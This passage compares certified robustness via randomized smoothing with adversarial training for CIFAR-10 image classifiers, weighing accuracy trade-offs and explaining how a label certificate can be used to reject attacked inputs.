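The argument against certificates is that they cover very little and greatly reduce accuracy. Emde and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models had certified accuracies of 56% to 59% at a radius that guarantees only 2.3/255, while the best adversarially trained model discussed earlier kept 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. De Palma confirms that in 2026 certified networks still have a worse trade-off between accuracy and robustness than adversarially trained ones. Smoothing also covers only perturbations added to the pixel values, as *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) explains, so a picture shifted by one pixel can fall outside the guarantee.

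The reply is that the 70.69% may fall when someone finds a better attack, as happened to nearly all the published defences that Croce and Hein tested. A better attack can't lower a certified accuracy. The objection seems stronger to me for someone who needs a usable classifier at 8/255 today, but the reply seems stronger for someone who can accept many rejections and expects only tiny perturbations.

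A system can use a label certificate to test for attacks. It computes the certificate for the image it receives, which may already be altered, and accepts the label only if the certified radius is at least the attacker's budget. The unaltered original then lies inside the certified ball, so the classifier must give it the same label. An attack within the budget therefore can't turn a correct label into an accepted wrong one, apart from smoothing's small chance of error. However, the system also rejects every clean image it can't certify to that radius, and an attacker can still cause rejections.
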